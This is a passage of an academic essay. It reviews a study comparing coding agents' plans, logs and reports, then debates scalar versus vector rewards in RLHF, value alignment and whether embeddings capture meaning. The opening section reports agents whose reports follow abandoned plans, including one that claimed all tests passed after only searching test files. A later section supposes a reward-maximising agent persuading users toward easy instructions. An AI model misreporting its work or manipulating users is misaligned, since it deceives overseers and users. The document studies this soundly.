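repair index = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

P, L and R are the sequences of action types in the plan, the log and the report, and |P| is the number of items in P. LCS is the length of the longest sequence that two records share in the same order, allowing gaps. Divergence is 0 if every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, and 1 if none does. The repair index runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the report resembles the plan more than the log.

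Suppose an agent plans to read a file, write a change and run the tests. It reads twice, writes, then reads and writes again, but never runs the tests. Two of the three planned steps appear in order, so divergence is 1/3. The agent then reports that it made the change and ran the tests. Both items match the plan but only one matches the log, so the repair index is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The report refers to one of the five logged actions, so omission is 0.8.

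"Repair" in this study means retelling events to fit the plan. It is almost the opposite of repair in conversation, where people openly address a misunderstanding.

| Measure | Sessions | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 2,646 | 0.357 | 0.333 |
| Omission | 5,115 | 0.906 | 0.949 |
| Repair index | 2,327 | 0.105 | 0 |

The numbers of sessions differ because many agents never stated a plan that the researchers could recover. Agents that did state one dropped about 28 per cent of its steps on average. Developers were no more likely to change an agent's code afterwards if the agent had strayed from its plan, so departing from a plan was not generally a sign of failure. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich see this as consistent with Suchman's view of plans.

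The omission figure means that reports mentioned about one action in eleven, but it is high partly because the researchers matched each claim in a report to at most one action. "I updated all twelve files" could therefore account for only one edit. The median report made four claims and the median session had 59 actions. A session with those numbers could not score below 1 − 4/59 ≈ 0.93, however honest the report was. In a separate test, a language model that saw only the report tried to reconstruct the types of action in the log. It scored about 0.2 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

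The repair index was positive, meaning that the report resembled the plan more than the log, in only 38.7 per cent of sessions. But the index rose by about 0.08 for each 0.1 increase in divergence. The typical report was closer to the log when agents had followed their plans exactly, and closer to the abandoned plan when they had departed from it furthest. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich take this to be a measurable, textual form of the reconstruction that Suchman described.

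Some of this pattern follows from the definitions. If divergence is 0, the whole plan is contained in the log, in order. Anything the report shares with the plan it must then also share with the log, so the repair index cannot be above 0. More generally:

repair index ≤ divergence × |P| / |R|

The highest possible score therefore rises as divergence rises. Reports don't have to reach that limit, so a rising average is still some evidence, but it is weaker than it looks. The researchers checked that the lengths of the three records did not explain the trend, but the problem remains. They could compare each plan and log with reports from other sessions to see how much of the trend appears even when the report is unrelated to the work.

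The six types are also very coarse. In one session the agent reported that all tests passed, but the only commands it had run were text searches through the test files. Searching with a command and running the tests both count as "running commands", so the measure cannot distinguish the planned step from another action of the same type. This again raises Suchman's question about what counts as carrying out a plan, and the coding scheme's standard is too loose.

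The study used another language model to read the plans and reports. The model agreed well enough with a human reader on which steps were planned, but not on whether the log supported a claim. Of 99 claims that the researchers also checked by hand, the model marked 67 per cent as supported and the human reader 36 per cent, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the overall rate of unsupported claims. All the sessions come from one collection, and 82.9 per cent of them used a single agent, Claude Code. The study's definition of "the plan" also combines task lists with remarks that agents made along the way, and the two often had little in common.

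Even a flawless version of this study would not show whether people reconstruct their actions in this way. Language models learn from what people have written, so a coding agent may be imitating the form of a tidy work report. It also usually has its earlier plan in the text it is working from, which could make the wording of its report closer to the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say that they cannot identify the cause from their data. The results also give no basis for choosing between Suchman and Simon, because an agent following a flexible strategy would also depart from the steps it first announced. Vera and Simon's definition would also count the agent's plans and reports as symbols whatever the results.

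## Can one number say what a person wants?

Developers train many language models, including those that write software, on people's choices between pairs of answers. A training procedure uses these choices to give each answer one number, and the model learns to produce answers with high numbers. This method assumes that what people want fits on a single scale. Suchman's objections to plans hardly apply to it, since nobody has to write down a goal or a sequence of steps.

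### How choices become a score

In decision theory, a utility score is shorthand for a pattern of choices and need not measure a feeling. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 when such a score exists. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, the person's preferences must meet four conditions:

- Completeness: she can rank any two prospects, if only as equally good.
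- Transitivity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z.
- Continuity: her preferences change gradually as the probabilities change.
- Independence: her preference between X and Y stays the same if both come with the same fixed chance of some third outcome.

If she meets all four, there is a function U such that

she weakly prefers X to Y if and only if E[U(X)] ≥ E[U(Y)]

where E[U(X)] is X's expected score, the same weighted total as in the scalar model's rule.

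The file-clearing agent's scores are 10 for a clean folder, 0 for no change and −500 for a lost letter. If its owner can either leave the files alone or accept a cleaning that succeeds with probability p and otherwise destroys the letter, she is indifferent when 10p − 500(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 500/510, or about 0.98. A score of −500 therefore means that she would accept the cleaning if the risk to her letter were below about 2 per cent. Doubling every score, or adding 7 to each, would not change any of her choices. If she would refuse the cleaning however small the risk to the letter, her preferences violate continuity, and no number for a lost letter is low enough to represent them.

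### Learning scores from comparisons

Few people could state such odds for every answer a chatbot might give. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters instead look at two answers and choose the better one. Researchers fit a reward model to these choices, which is a program that gives each answer a score, and then train the chatbot to score highly. Raters are not perfectly consistent, so the fitting usually relies on the Boltzmann choice rule:

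P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

The probability that someone chooses c rises with its expected score. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she picks the best option more and more reliably. With two answers x and y, whose scores are r(x) and r(y), the rule becomes

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(x) − r(y))))

Fitting adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If 75 out of 100 raters choose x and β is 1, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln 3, or about 1.1.

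When raters split evenly between two answers, both answers get the same score, whatever caused the split. All the raters may have thought the answers equally good, half may have strongly preferred each one, or everyone may have been unable to decide and clicked at random. Some developers also reduce disagreement before the fitting starts. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI selected annotators for GPT-3 who had a high rate of agreement (76 per cent).

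### A small improvement that settles nothing

Suppose the owner's laptop has become slow, and the agent offers two ways to fix it. Cleaning A makes it fast again but deletes most of her old drafts. Cleaning B keeps every draft but speeds the laptop up only slightly. She cares about both speed and her drafts, and ranks neither option above the other. The agent then offers A+, which is the same as A except that it keeps one more year of drafts. She prefers A+ to A, but she still doesn't prefer A+ to B.

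If a higher score means that she prefers an option, no single score fits:

1. She prefers neither A nor B, so U(A) = U(B).
2. She prefers A+ to A, so U(A+) > U(A).
3. It follows that U(A+) > U(B), so she should prefer A+ to B, and she doesn't.

Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument against completeness. If she had thought A and B exactly equal, any improvement to A would have made her prefer it to B. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a pair like A and B a preferential gap. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They also cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences, and conclude that a utility function can only approximate what people prefer.

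A defender of single scores can reply that people notice only differences above a certain size. Suppose A scores 5, B scores 5.5 and A+ scores 6.2, and she prefers one option to another only when its score is more than 1 higher. These numbers reproduce everything in the example. But suppose there is also an option B+, which is B with enough extra speed that she prefers it to B. Whatever the scores and margin, she must prefer A+ to B if A scores at least as high as B, and B+ to A if B scores higher. So if she remains undecided both between A+ and B and between B+ and A, a single score with a margin can't represent her preferences either.

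Another reply is that she ought to make up her mind, because people with preferential gaps can be exploited. She might swap A+ for B, then B for A, and end up with something worse than she started with. Johan Gustafsson used such an argument in 2022 to defend completeness. Elliott Thornley answered that she can protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree with him. Under Thornley's policy, whether she accepts A depends on what she was offered before, so a score for A alone cannot represent her choice.

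A reward model could be fitted to choices like hers without producing an error message. Suppose many raters share her attitudes and click at random when they can't decide. The middle column below gives invented results for equal numbers of each comparison, and the right-hand column gives the percentages implied by the best-fitting single scores.

| Comparison | Raters' choices | Fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
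| A+ over A | 90% | 76% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 64% |
| B over A | 50% | 64% |

The fitted scores rank A+ above B and B above A, although the raters had no preference between A+ and B or between B and A. An agent trained to maximise the scores would choose A+ over B every time.

### Several numbers instead of one

A vector can represent the gap. Score each option for speed and for drafts kept, in that order:

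A = (3, 1), B = (1, 3), A+ = (3, 2)

One option dominates another if it is at least as high in every entry and higher in at least one. Suppose the owner prefers an option only when it dominates. A+ dominates A because the speeds are equal and A+ has 2 for drafts where A has 1. A and A+ are both faster than B but keep fewer drafts, so there is no dominance in either direction. If B+ is (2, 3), it dominates B but not A, so vectors also fit the case that the margin did not fit.

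Dominance alone ranks few pairs, however. It leaves (3, 1) and (2.9, 100) unranked, though almost anyone would give up a little speed to keep a hundred times as many drafts. A realistic model of the owner would need to include some trade-offs between entries and still leave some pairs unranked.

The best-known case for vectors in reinforcement learning is *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a reply to *Reward is Enough* by David Silver and colleagues. Silver and colleagues had proposed that intelligence can be understood as serving the maximisation of a scalar reward, which they said could represent weighted combinations of several objectives. Vamplew and colleagues object that weighted sums miss some good compromises. Suppose the options are (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.5, 1.5). If the entries have weights w and 1 − w, the compromise always scores 1.5, while one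 of the extremes scores at least 2, so no weights select the compromise, even for someone who badly wants some of each. A different scalar, such as the smaller of the two entries, would select it, so the example counts against weighted sums but not against scalars in general.

Their example of a lexicographic order is harder to represent with a single number. The owner might want to keep as many drafts as possible and consider speed only to break ties. A single real-valued score can always represent this order for a finite list of options, but not when both quantities can vary continuously.

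Vamplew and colleagues also give a practical reason for keeping rewards separate. When the owner's priorities change, for instance because she has copied her drafts to another disk, an agent that has learned how its actions affect each entry can adjust its behaviour almost at once. An agent that has observed only the total lacks the information to do this. This advantage does not depend on whether people have preferential gaps.

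Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that keeping a vector's entries separate only defers the comparison between them. To act, the agent must eventually weight them, break the tie arbitrarily or ask a person, and he thinks that asking about every decision does not scale. That is true, but the owner might well want the agent to ask before it deletes her drafts. A vector can at least help the agent recognise cases worth asking about.

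### Deciding what counts

Ethnomethodologists have a different objection, which applies to vectors as much as to single scores. Before anyone can enter a 3 for "drafts kept", someone has to decide whether a page of notes is a draft. Adding a separate entry for notes creates another category with its own doubtful cases.

The main evidence is Garfinkel's study of the coders who went beyond their written instructions. They read the folders of a psychiatric outpatient clinic at UCLA and filled in a coding sheet for a study of how the clinic selected patients for treatment. In *Studies in Ethnomethodology*, Garfinkel reports that the coders used what they knew about how the clinic worked to interpret the instructions and to decide whether something in a folder counted as an answer. But the coding was meant to find out how the clinic worked. Suppose a folder contains no record of a first interview.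 A coder who believes that the clinic interviews everyone may blame careless filing and code the patient as interviewed. The results will then seem to confirm that everyone had an interview.

Researchers usually check coding by having two people code the same folders and counting how often they agree. Garfinkel pointed out that this compares only the results. If both coders believe that the clinic interviews everyone, they will agree about the folder with the missing record, and both may be wrong. He did not show that most of the coders' answers were wrong. Relying on background knowledge is also not a fault in itself, since a doctor needs to know anatomy to read an X-ray.

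Garfinkel's argument from the coding study can be extended to people who rate chatbot answers. Suppose a user asks how to clear temporary files. One answer gives a command that deletes them all, and the other asks which folders the user wants to keep. To choose the more helpful answer, a rater must imagine who is asking. An experienced administrator would probably want the command, while someone with photographs in a folder named "temp" would be better off with the question. If the designer asks for separate ratings of helpfulness and caution, the rater has to make two such judgements.

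Research on other kinds of labelling gives the extension some support. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) studies commercial image annotation and defines it as a sense-making practice, in which annotators give data meaning by labelling it. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) review work on data annotation from 2020 to 2025 and criticise the assumption that disagreement among annotators is technical noise. Some disagreement surely is noise, because raters get tired and misread things. But it can be hard to tell which disagreements are noise, because a tired rater and one who imagined a different user may click on the same answer.

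Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that judging whether an action was helpful requires estimating the other person's goal and then asking whether the action served it, so helpfulness is not simply an observable feature of the action. In their proposed model of choice, people evaluate the options under each concept, weigh these evaluations against each other where they can, and then decide. An ethnomethodologist would ask how the evaluation procedure identifies someone's goal on a particular occasion, since this is like the judgement Garfinkel's coders had to supply. Making the occasion an input, as Kaplan did, would again leave unexplained how the procedure identifies what matters about it.

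### What 94 papers took values to be

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act according to what people want or value. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked what these researchers take human values to be. They started from four influential papers and found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by number of citations, discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two annotators read each paper and answered a fixed set of questions about it. The table gives some of the results and how often the annotators agreed on each question.

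| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84.2% |
| Treats preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 85.5% |
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75.1% |
| Describes values "thinly" | 66% | 52.8% |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51.0% |

A "thin" description of a value is purely instrumental or calculative, while a "thick" one places the value in its social setting. Only 3 per cent of the papers gave a thick description, and 91 per cent did not specify which groups' values an AI system should follow.

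The findings about measurement and preferences are the most secure, because the annotators mostly agreed on them. The last two rows of the table are much weaker. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85 per cent, but the average across the fifteen questions they list is about 70 per cent. They also report that 29 papers gave the number of human raters, and that 77 per cent of the papers with human raters did not. These figures can't both be right, because they imply about 126 papers with human raters, and the sample had only 94 papers.

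The sampling method probably raised some of the percentages. Three of the four starting papers are about learning from human preferences or feedback, so papers that cite them were likely to use preferences too. The review is good evidence about that body of work, but it could under-represent researchers who approach alignment in other ways.

Smart and colleagues also had difficulties similar to those of Garfinkel's coders. After a first round of reading, they added the question about whether a paper defines values, and they write that their questions may not fully specify the judgements involved. They don't claim that their survey is objective, and they reject the assumption that annotators are interchangeable.

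They go further and argue that anyone who uses preference optimisation is committed to believing that values are individual, static and reducible to a single scale. This does not follow, because researchers can use a simple measure without believing that it captures everything about its subject. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI made this distinction in one of the four starting papers, writing that their procedure aligned GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

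### Where a single score is enough

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think scalar rewards are appropriate in fairly narrow contexts. Someone buying groceries usually knows how much extra she would pay for better quality, and someone planning a trip can trade time against comfort. Because people are willing to make these comparisons, their preferences in those contexts may well be complete. Raters also have a narrow task when they judge how well an answer follows an instruction. They are not judging whether the answer is good for the user's life as a whole, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not expect the scores to carry over to other contexts.

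A designer might try to cover many contexts with a reward R(s, c), where s is the current state and c is the user's current instruction. An agent that maximizes the sum of these rewards over time has an incentive to steer the user toward instructions that are easy to satisfy. If emptying folders yields more reward than sorting photographs, for example, the agent has a reason to persuade the user that she wants her folders emptied. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the agent complete preferences within each schedule of instructions but none between schedules. These preferential gaps are meant to make the agent safer, though they say it is unclear how to build such agents at scale.

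For Spizzirri, the problem begins when a specification stops changing. His "specification trap" combines three difficulties. Records of what people chose don't establish what anyone ought to value, some values have no common measure, and a fixed account of values will stop fitting as AI systems change the world around them. He illustrates the last with an assistant that must get a user's consent before doing anything important. Over the years, users come to trust it so much that they approve things they would once have refused. The assistant still gets explicit approval, but people may now want to know whether users were manipulated into giving it, which the original rule did not address.

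In Spizzirri's view, a specification becomes a trap when it stops updating from the process it governs. Garfinkel's et cetera clause suggests why this matters, since the flatmates' rule about cooking stayed usable only because both could still decide what it covered. Spizzirri argues that retraining a reward model each month doesn't avoid the trap, because the system still optimises a fixed target between updates. He calls the result "a fresher dead snapshot". He wants systems whose values form and change through continuing interaction, but admits that nobody knows whether this is possible.

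This is a lot to require if the fixed target is a good one and the updates are frequent. Openness alone also wouldn't settle what people ought to value, because an agent that learns continuously from people's choices still learns only what they chose. Spizzirri accepts that closed specifications are often adequate for tools with limited tasks and outside monitoring, and his warning is about systems that act much more independently.

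For a limited task, a score can usefully summarize what someone wants without being a theory of what she means. The −500 penalty for losing a letter may guide the file-clearing agent well for years. If the letter becomes evidence in a court case, its owner will see that the penalty is now far too small, because she knows what the letter is for, but the agent will keep using −500 until somebody changes it.

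## Do vectors capture what words mean in use?

Before an agent can score different ways of clearing the temporary files, it has to interpret the words "temporary files". Current language models do this with embeddings, which represent words as lists of values. Ethnomethodologists criticised this way of representing meaning before these models existed, when people still wrote the lists by hand.

### "Uncle" as a list of features

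Componential analysis defines words by breaking their meanings into smaller parts that other words share. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give the example of "dog", which on the linguist Jerrold Katz's theory breaks down into markers such as animate, mammal and canine. Anthropologists who studied how cultures classify things used the method on kinship terms, because a few features can separate many of them. Three are enough for these words:

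| Word | Male | One generation up | Direct line |
|---|---|---|---|
| father | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| uncle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| aunt | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A relative is in the direct line if the speaker descends from him or her. Each row is a vector, so one can calculate cosines:

cos(uncle, father) = 2 / (√2 × √3) ≈ 0.82

cos(uncle, aunt) = 1 / (√2 × 1) ≈ 0.71

By this measure "uncle" is closer to "father" (0.82) than to "aunt" (0.71). But if the analyst writes −1 instead of 0 for a missing feature, both cosines become 1/3. Both codings separate the three words equally well, so the original difference comes from the notation rather than from anything about families.

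Suppose a child calls a friend of her parents "uncle". He is male, belongs to her parents' generation and is not in her direct line, so (1, 1, 0) fits him, but it also fits other unrelated men of that generation. The analyst will therefore add a fourth feature, "relative". The friend scores 0 on it, so the child's use of the word counts as a mistake. Yet the adults at her birthday party won't correct her, since her parents may have taught her to call him that. If a doctor asks about her uncles because of an inherited disease, the same adults will leave him out without thinking that they have changed their minds.

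The analyst can reasonably reply that "uncle" has two senses, one for relatives and one for family friends, and dictionaries separate them too. But someone still has to decide which sense the doctor wants. The family-friend sense also has no tidy list of features, because a friend who quarrels with the parents may stop being "uncle" even though his age, sex and ancestry have not changed.

### Wieder's society of puppets

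Lawrence Wieder, one of Garfinkel's first students, asked what theories of this kind take for granted. His chapter *On meaning by rule* (1970) distinguishes two of them, according to a summary in *Polysemy, pragmatics and puppetry*, a 2026 post on the blog Making Science Public. In the theory of corresponding marks, a name stands only for a set of features. "Uncle" corresponds to "male" and "one generation up", without anyone having to look at a man. In the theory of tokens, speakers call something an apple after looking at it and checking that it is round, red and shiny.

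Wieder examined the theory of marks using a method borrowed from Schütz. He imagined puppets that do only what the theory describes, and asked what sort of society they would form. These puppets only talk. Things have whatever features the puppets attribute to them, so the puppets cannot lie, because there is nothing else to compare a remark with. They also have no use for "here" or "there", since they have no points of view. Wieder then observed that the theory suits a computer, which "treats all inputs as marks", and compared the computer to a blind man in a straitjacket who can only listen and speak.

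The theory of tokens lets its model language users see the things they name, but Wieder thought that it still left out how people fit a name to a thing, and kept only the result. Someone fetching apples for a pie has to decide whether a green, bruised one will do, and may have to defend the choice in the kitchen. Other ethnomethodologists studied the same work in official settings, where a coroner, for example, has to decide what to make of an empty pill bottle because a definition of suicide doesn't settle it. Bilmes, in *Meaning in Talk*, recalls the ethnomethodologists' point that Durkheim's famous findings about suicide depended on officials who had classified some deaths as suicides and others not.

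A post on the blog Making Science Public extends the argument to language models, which it calls the most sophisticated processors of marks ever built. The post argues that the theory of tokens does not exempt models from this criticism, because the way a model fits words to things is hidden and unaccountable, and another person who is present cannot correct it. The application to language models is the blog's own, since the chapter mentions computers only briefly.

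The puppets are a good objection to a theory of meaning because they show what it leaves out, but they are a weaker objection to a machine. A computer can treat every input as a mark and still respond to the world, provided the world affects which marks come in. If a program reports that a folder is empty and the computer's own listing shows forty files, the report can be checked against the listing. The claim about correction is also too strong. Users often tell a model that it has misunderstood them, and it often changes its answer, whether or not that counts as repair.

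### Learning meanings from neighbouring words

In the 1950s the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed a way to study meaning without lists of features. According to the distributional hypothesis, words that appear in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings, so one can learn about a word from what Firth called "the company it keeps". The simplest method is to count how often words appear near each other. The table gives invented counts for three words and three of their neighbours.

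| Word | Near "birthday" | Near "visited" | Near "overdue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| uncle | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| aunt | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| invoice | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The cosine is 0.99 for "uncle" and "aunt" and 0.10 for "uncle" and "invoice". Real systems use far more text, and they usually adjust a few hundred numbers per word until these predict the neighbouring words well, rather than storing raw counts. The result is a fixed embedding, with one vector for each word.

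Fixed embeddings avoid one of the difficulties with "uncle". Each use of the word for a family friend in the training texts slightly affects its vector, so the courtesy sense counts as evidence instead of an error. Suchman's objection to hand-written lists of background knowledge mostly doesn't apply to these vectors, because nobody wrote them by hand, although somebody still chose the training texts.

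Ethnomethodologists also objected to treating meaning as a stable property of words. This objection clearly applies to fixed embeddings, which give each word a single vector. The word "bat" may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. If its uses for the animal pointed towards (1, 0) and its uses for the equipment towards (0, 1), and both were equally common, its vector would end up near (½, ½). That vector has a cosine of about 0.71 with each direction and fits neither sense.

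### Vectors that change with the text

Current language models begin with a fixed vector for each token, which is a word or part of a word, and then revise it in the light of the surrounding tokens. In a much simplified form, one revision looks like this:

xᵢ′ = aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is the old vector of token i and xᵢ′ the new one. The weights aᵢ₁ to aᵢₙ add up to 1 and set how much each token counts. The model calculates them from the vectors. In "Out of the cave flew a bat", if "bat" starts at (1, 1), "cave" is (2, 0) and each gets a weight of one half, the new vector for "bat" is (1.5, 0.5). Its cosine with the animal direction rises from 0.71 to 0.95. In a sentence about a sports shop, the vector would move the other way. Real models transform the vectors before mixing them, add the mixture to the old vector and repeat the process through many layers. Training sets the numbers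 that control these steps. The model predicts the next token in a text, and the training procedure adjusts those numbers to make the actual next token more probable.

These contextual embeddings answer the complaint that a vector gives a word the same meaning wherever it occurs. They can also reflect earlier remarks. If the owner mentioned an hour ago that her holiday photographs are in "temp", that remark can affect the vectors for "clear the temporary files", as long as it is still in the text the model is processing.

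Contextual embeddings partly address Garfinkel's point that a later remark may settle what an earlier one meant. In a model that writes from left to right, the vector for a word draws only on the text up to that point, so "but not the photos" cannot change the vector already computed for "temporary". But the vectors for the later words draw on both remarks, and the model uses them to produce its reply, so it can respond to the request as the owner has since clarified it. Contextual embeddings do not capture anything that never reaches the text.

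### Surrounding text and surrounding situation

Linguists call the text around an expression its co-text. Its context also includes the situation in which somebody uses it. Durt argues in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* that people who credit language models with understanding context confuse the two. For example, "This is a very insightful paper" may be sincere praise or sarcasm. A listener who knows that the paper harshly criticized the speaker's own work can probably tell which, even if nobody has written that fact down.

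Durt is replying to the computer scientist Christopher Manning, who argued in 2022 that understanding meaning consists of understanding a network of connections between linguistic forms. Manning's example was the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has never seen or heard one learns part of the word's meaning when told it is like a traditional Indian oboe. Language models learn such connections in huge numbers, so Manning concluded that they learn meanings too.

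Durt answers that the comparison with an oboe helps only because the listener already knows something about music. A person who knew how every word relates to every other, but not what any of them meant, would be like someone who had learned all the patterns in a Chinese book without knowing Chinese. Garfinkel's students had the same problem with the couple's conversation. Readers normally avoid it because they rely on an understanding that the text doesn't contain.

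Durt thinks that processing co-text can make up for missing context to a remarkable degree, because the patterns come from what people wrote in real situations. A model trained on many complaints about lost pictures may warn the owner about photographs that her request never mentioned. He therefore does not conclude that language models merely repeat what they have read. He does claim that they do not understand language at all, but this depends on his view that understanding requires access to something beyond text. Someone who defines understanding by performance will reject that requirement, but can still agree with everything he says about how co-text compensates for missing context.

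### Language as something people do

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, doubt that there is a complete thing for vectors to capture. They say that people who make strong claims for language models assume that a language is a finished, stable object and that data can contain everything essential about it. They argue instead from enactivism, an approach in cognitive science that begins with what living beings do to keep themselves going. Enactivists treat language as an activity, so they prefer the verb "languaging". In their view, every remark is incomplete, because somebody has to respond to it and because it may settle one difficulty between the speakers while creating another. Birhane and McGann compare records of talk to water taken from a river, which is no longer the river however much one takes.

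Birhane and McGann say that models lack three things human speakers have: a body, a part in a shared activity, and something to lose. Their main example is "algospeak". Social media companies use software that hides posts containing certain words, so users write "unalive" for "dead" and "accountant" for "sex worker". Users invented these words because the subjects mattered to them, and readers understood because they shared the problem. Birhane and McGann accept that a model can adopt a new word from its prompt, but they doubt that it would invent one because it badly needed to say something.

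The argument from incompleteness is weaker than it may seem. Children learn to talk from a tiny sample of their language, and an engineer can train a useful model without believing that the data are complete. Some of the examples are also dated, including a conversation from April 2023 in which ChatGPT lost track of what was being discussed, and a study in which 25 jokes made up more than 90 per cent of the 1,008 that the chatbot told. Current models keep track of much longer exchanges. Birhane and McGann also make the fair point that an airliner teaches us little about how hummingbirds fly, but both can fly despite working differently.

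Even a better model has nothing to lose. If an AI agent deletes the wrong folder, the owner loses her photographs and the agent loses nothing. It is less clear that words need such stakes to have meaning. A bored clerk reading out train times may not care whether anyone catches a train, but the times still mean the same thing. An enactivist can answer that the clerk belongs to a community in which people do care. But then a model's words might get their meaning from that community too.

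### How could a vector refer to anything?

Coelho Mollo and Millière defend a version of that idea. Their starting point is Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem of 1990. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would go from symbols to more symbols and never arrive at a thing. Replacing symbols with vectors does not seem to help, and they call this the vector grounding problem. They find that people use the word "grounding" for five different connections:

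- Referential grounding connects a representation to something in the world, as "Paris" refers to the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to perception and movement, as "football" goes with the sight and feel of kicking a ball.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words, as "bachelor" goes with "unmarried".
- Communicative grounding is what speakers do to establish that they have understood each other.
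- Epistemic grounding connects it to facts stored in a database.

They argue that only referential grounding connects representations to the world, because the other kinds link one representation to another. Drawing on theories of how mental states come to be about things, they say that referential grounding requires a causal connection and the right kind of history. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke can't be wrong about fire because it has no function of indicating it. A nerve cell that evolved to detect edges does have such a function, so it makes an error if it fires when no edge is there.

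Language models have the causal connection indirectly, through the people who wrote their training texts. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people are connected to enriched uranium in the same way. They have never been near any, but other speakers link them to somebody who has. As for history, training a model to predict the next word gives it a function that depends only on text. Training on human feedback usually also rewards truthful answers, so a false answer fails by a standard outside language. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that this is enough for the model's representations to refer.

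They put less weight on an experiment in which researchers showed GPT-3 some colour names with codes for the amounts of red, green and blue in each. GPT-3 then supplied good codes for names that were not in the examples. The layout of its colour words seems to match the layout of the colours, but matching structure is not enough for reference, because some mapping exists between almost any two sets of things.

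The weakness in their case is that raters reward answers they believe to be true. Where the raters are mistaken, the model's history does not settle whether its job was to tell the truth or to agree with them. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) raises a more general difficulty, taken from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Imagine someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Her past sums fit addition, but they also fit "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Nothing in her past use of "plus" shows that 68 plus 57 should be 125 rather than 5. In the same way, success on cases close to the training data does not justify expecting a model's words to keep their meaning elsewhere.

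Kripke's puzzle is as much a problem for people as for machines, so it cannot show that machines are worse off. His own solution was that other members of a community check a speaker's answers as she gives them. On this view, the standard comes from continuing correction rather than a record of past use, which is much closer to Garfinkel's account of how the flatmates' rule about cooking stays usable.

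Coelho Mollo and Millière say they are not claiming that models understand anything. If they are right, a model's vector for "uncle" is about uncles, but the model may still be unable to tell what a particular child means by calling a particular man her uncle. They accept that two speakers may connect the same word to the world differently and have to work out a common way of using it. They set that work aside because it presupposes representations that already refer. Ethnomethodologists make it their main subject, so the two sides are answering different questions and can both be right.

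### Vectors as a mechanism

Another reply to the critics works even if vectors refer to nothing. If the meaning of a word lies in its use, as the later Wittgenstein held, vectors help produce that use. Whether they capture meaning would then be the wrong question, like asking whether the muscles of the hand capture a greeting. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) takes this view of the models' abilities, declaring "What counts is use!" It notes that children use language in sophisticated ways before they can judge explicitly whether a sentence is grammatical. Wallis (2026), in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, reaches a similar conclusion from within enactivism, the approach that Birhane and McGann rely on, and contends that language models do not understand language but do it.

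However, Wittgenstein meant more by "use" than patterns of words. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) stresses that he placed language within a form of life, the shared activities and responses that let people tell correct uses from incorrect ones. Gubelmann argued in 2024 that training on human feedback brings models under norms of this kind, so their words have meaning in Wittgenstein's sense. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) replies that being used in a practice is different from taking part in it. A referee's whistle has a definite role in football without taking part in the game. Participants can give reasons, make commitments and be held responsible for them.

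This distinction is useful because one can observe who has to answer for a mistake. But it concerns the role people give a system, and a system with a different role could use the same vectors. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* also requires a participant to be conscious, which is much harder to check. Wittgenstein might not support this requirement. *Asymmetric Communication* reads him as saying that understanding is a capacity people show by taking part competently, not something private that accompanies correct behaviour.

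On the mechanism view, a high cosine similarity between "temporary files" and a folder called "temp" is a fact about how a file-clearing agent works, not evidence that the owner meant that folder. The designer still has to find out whether the agent leaves the photographs alone.

### Do images, tools and conversation supply the situation?

An agent today can look at a screenshot, list the files in a folder and open one, so it can process more than what people wrote in the past. Durt thinks this makes no fundamental difference, because sensors and motors would only give a model more co-text, meaning data that relate to other data. Everything does reach the model as tokens, but a folder listing made a second ago differs from an article about folders, because the listing changes when the owner adds a picture. A similar argument would show that a brain never gets beyond nerve impulses. Durt can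 answer that living beings find things meaningful before they have any words, as he believes. His argument then depends on that belief, and the distinction between co-text and context adds little to it.

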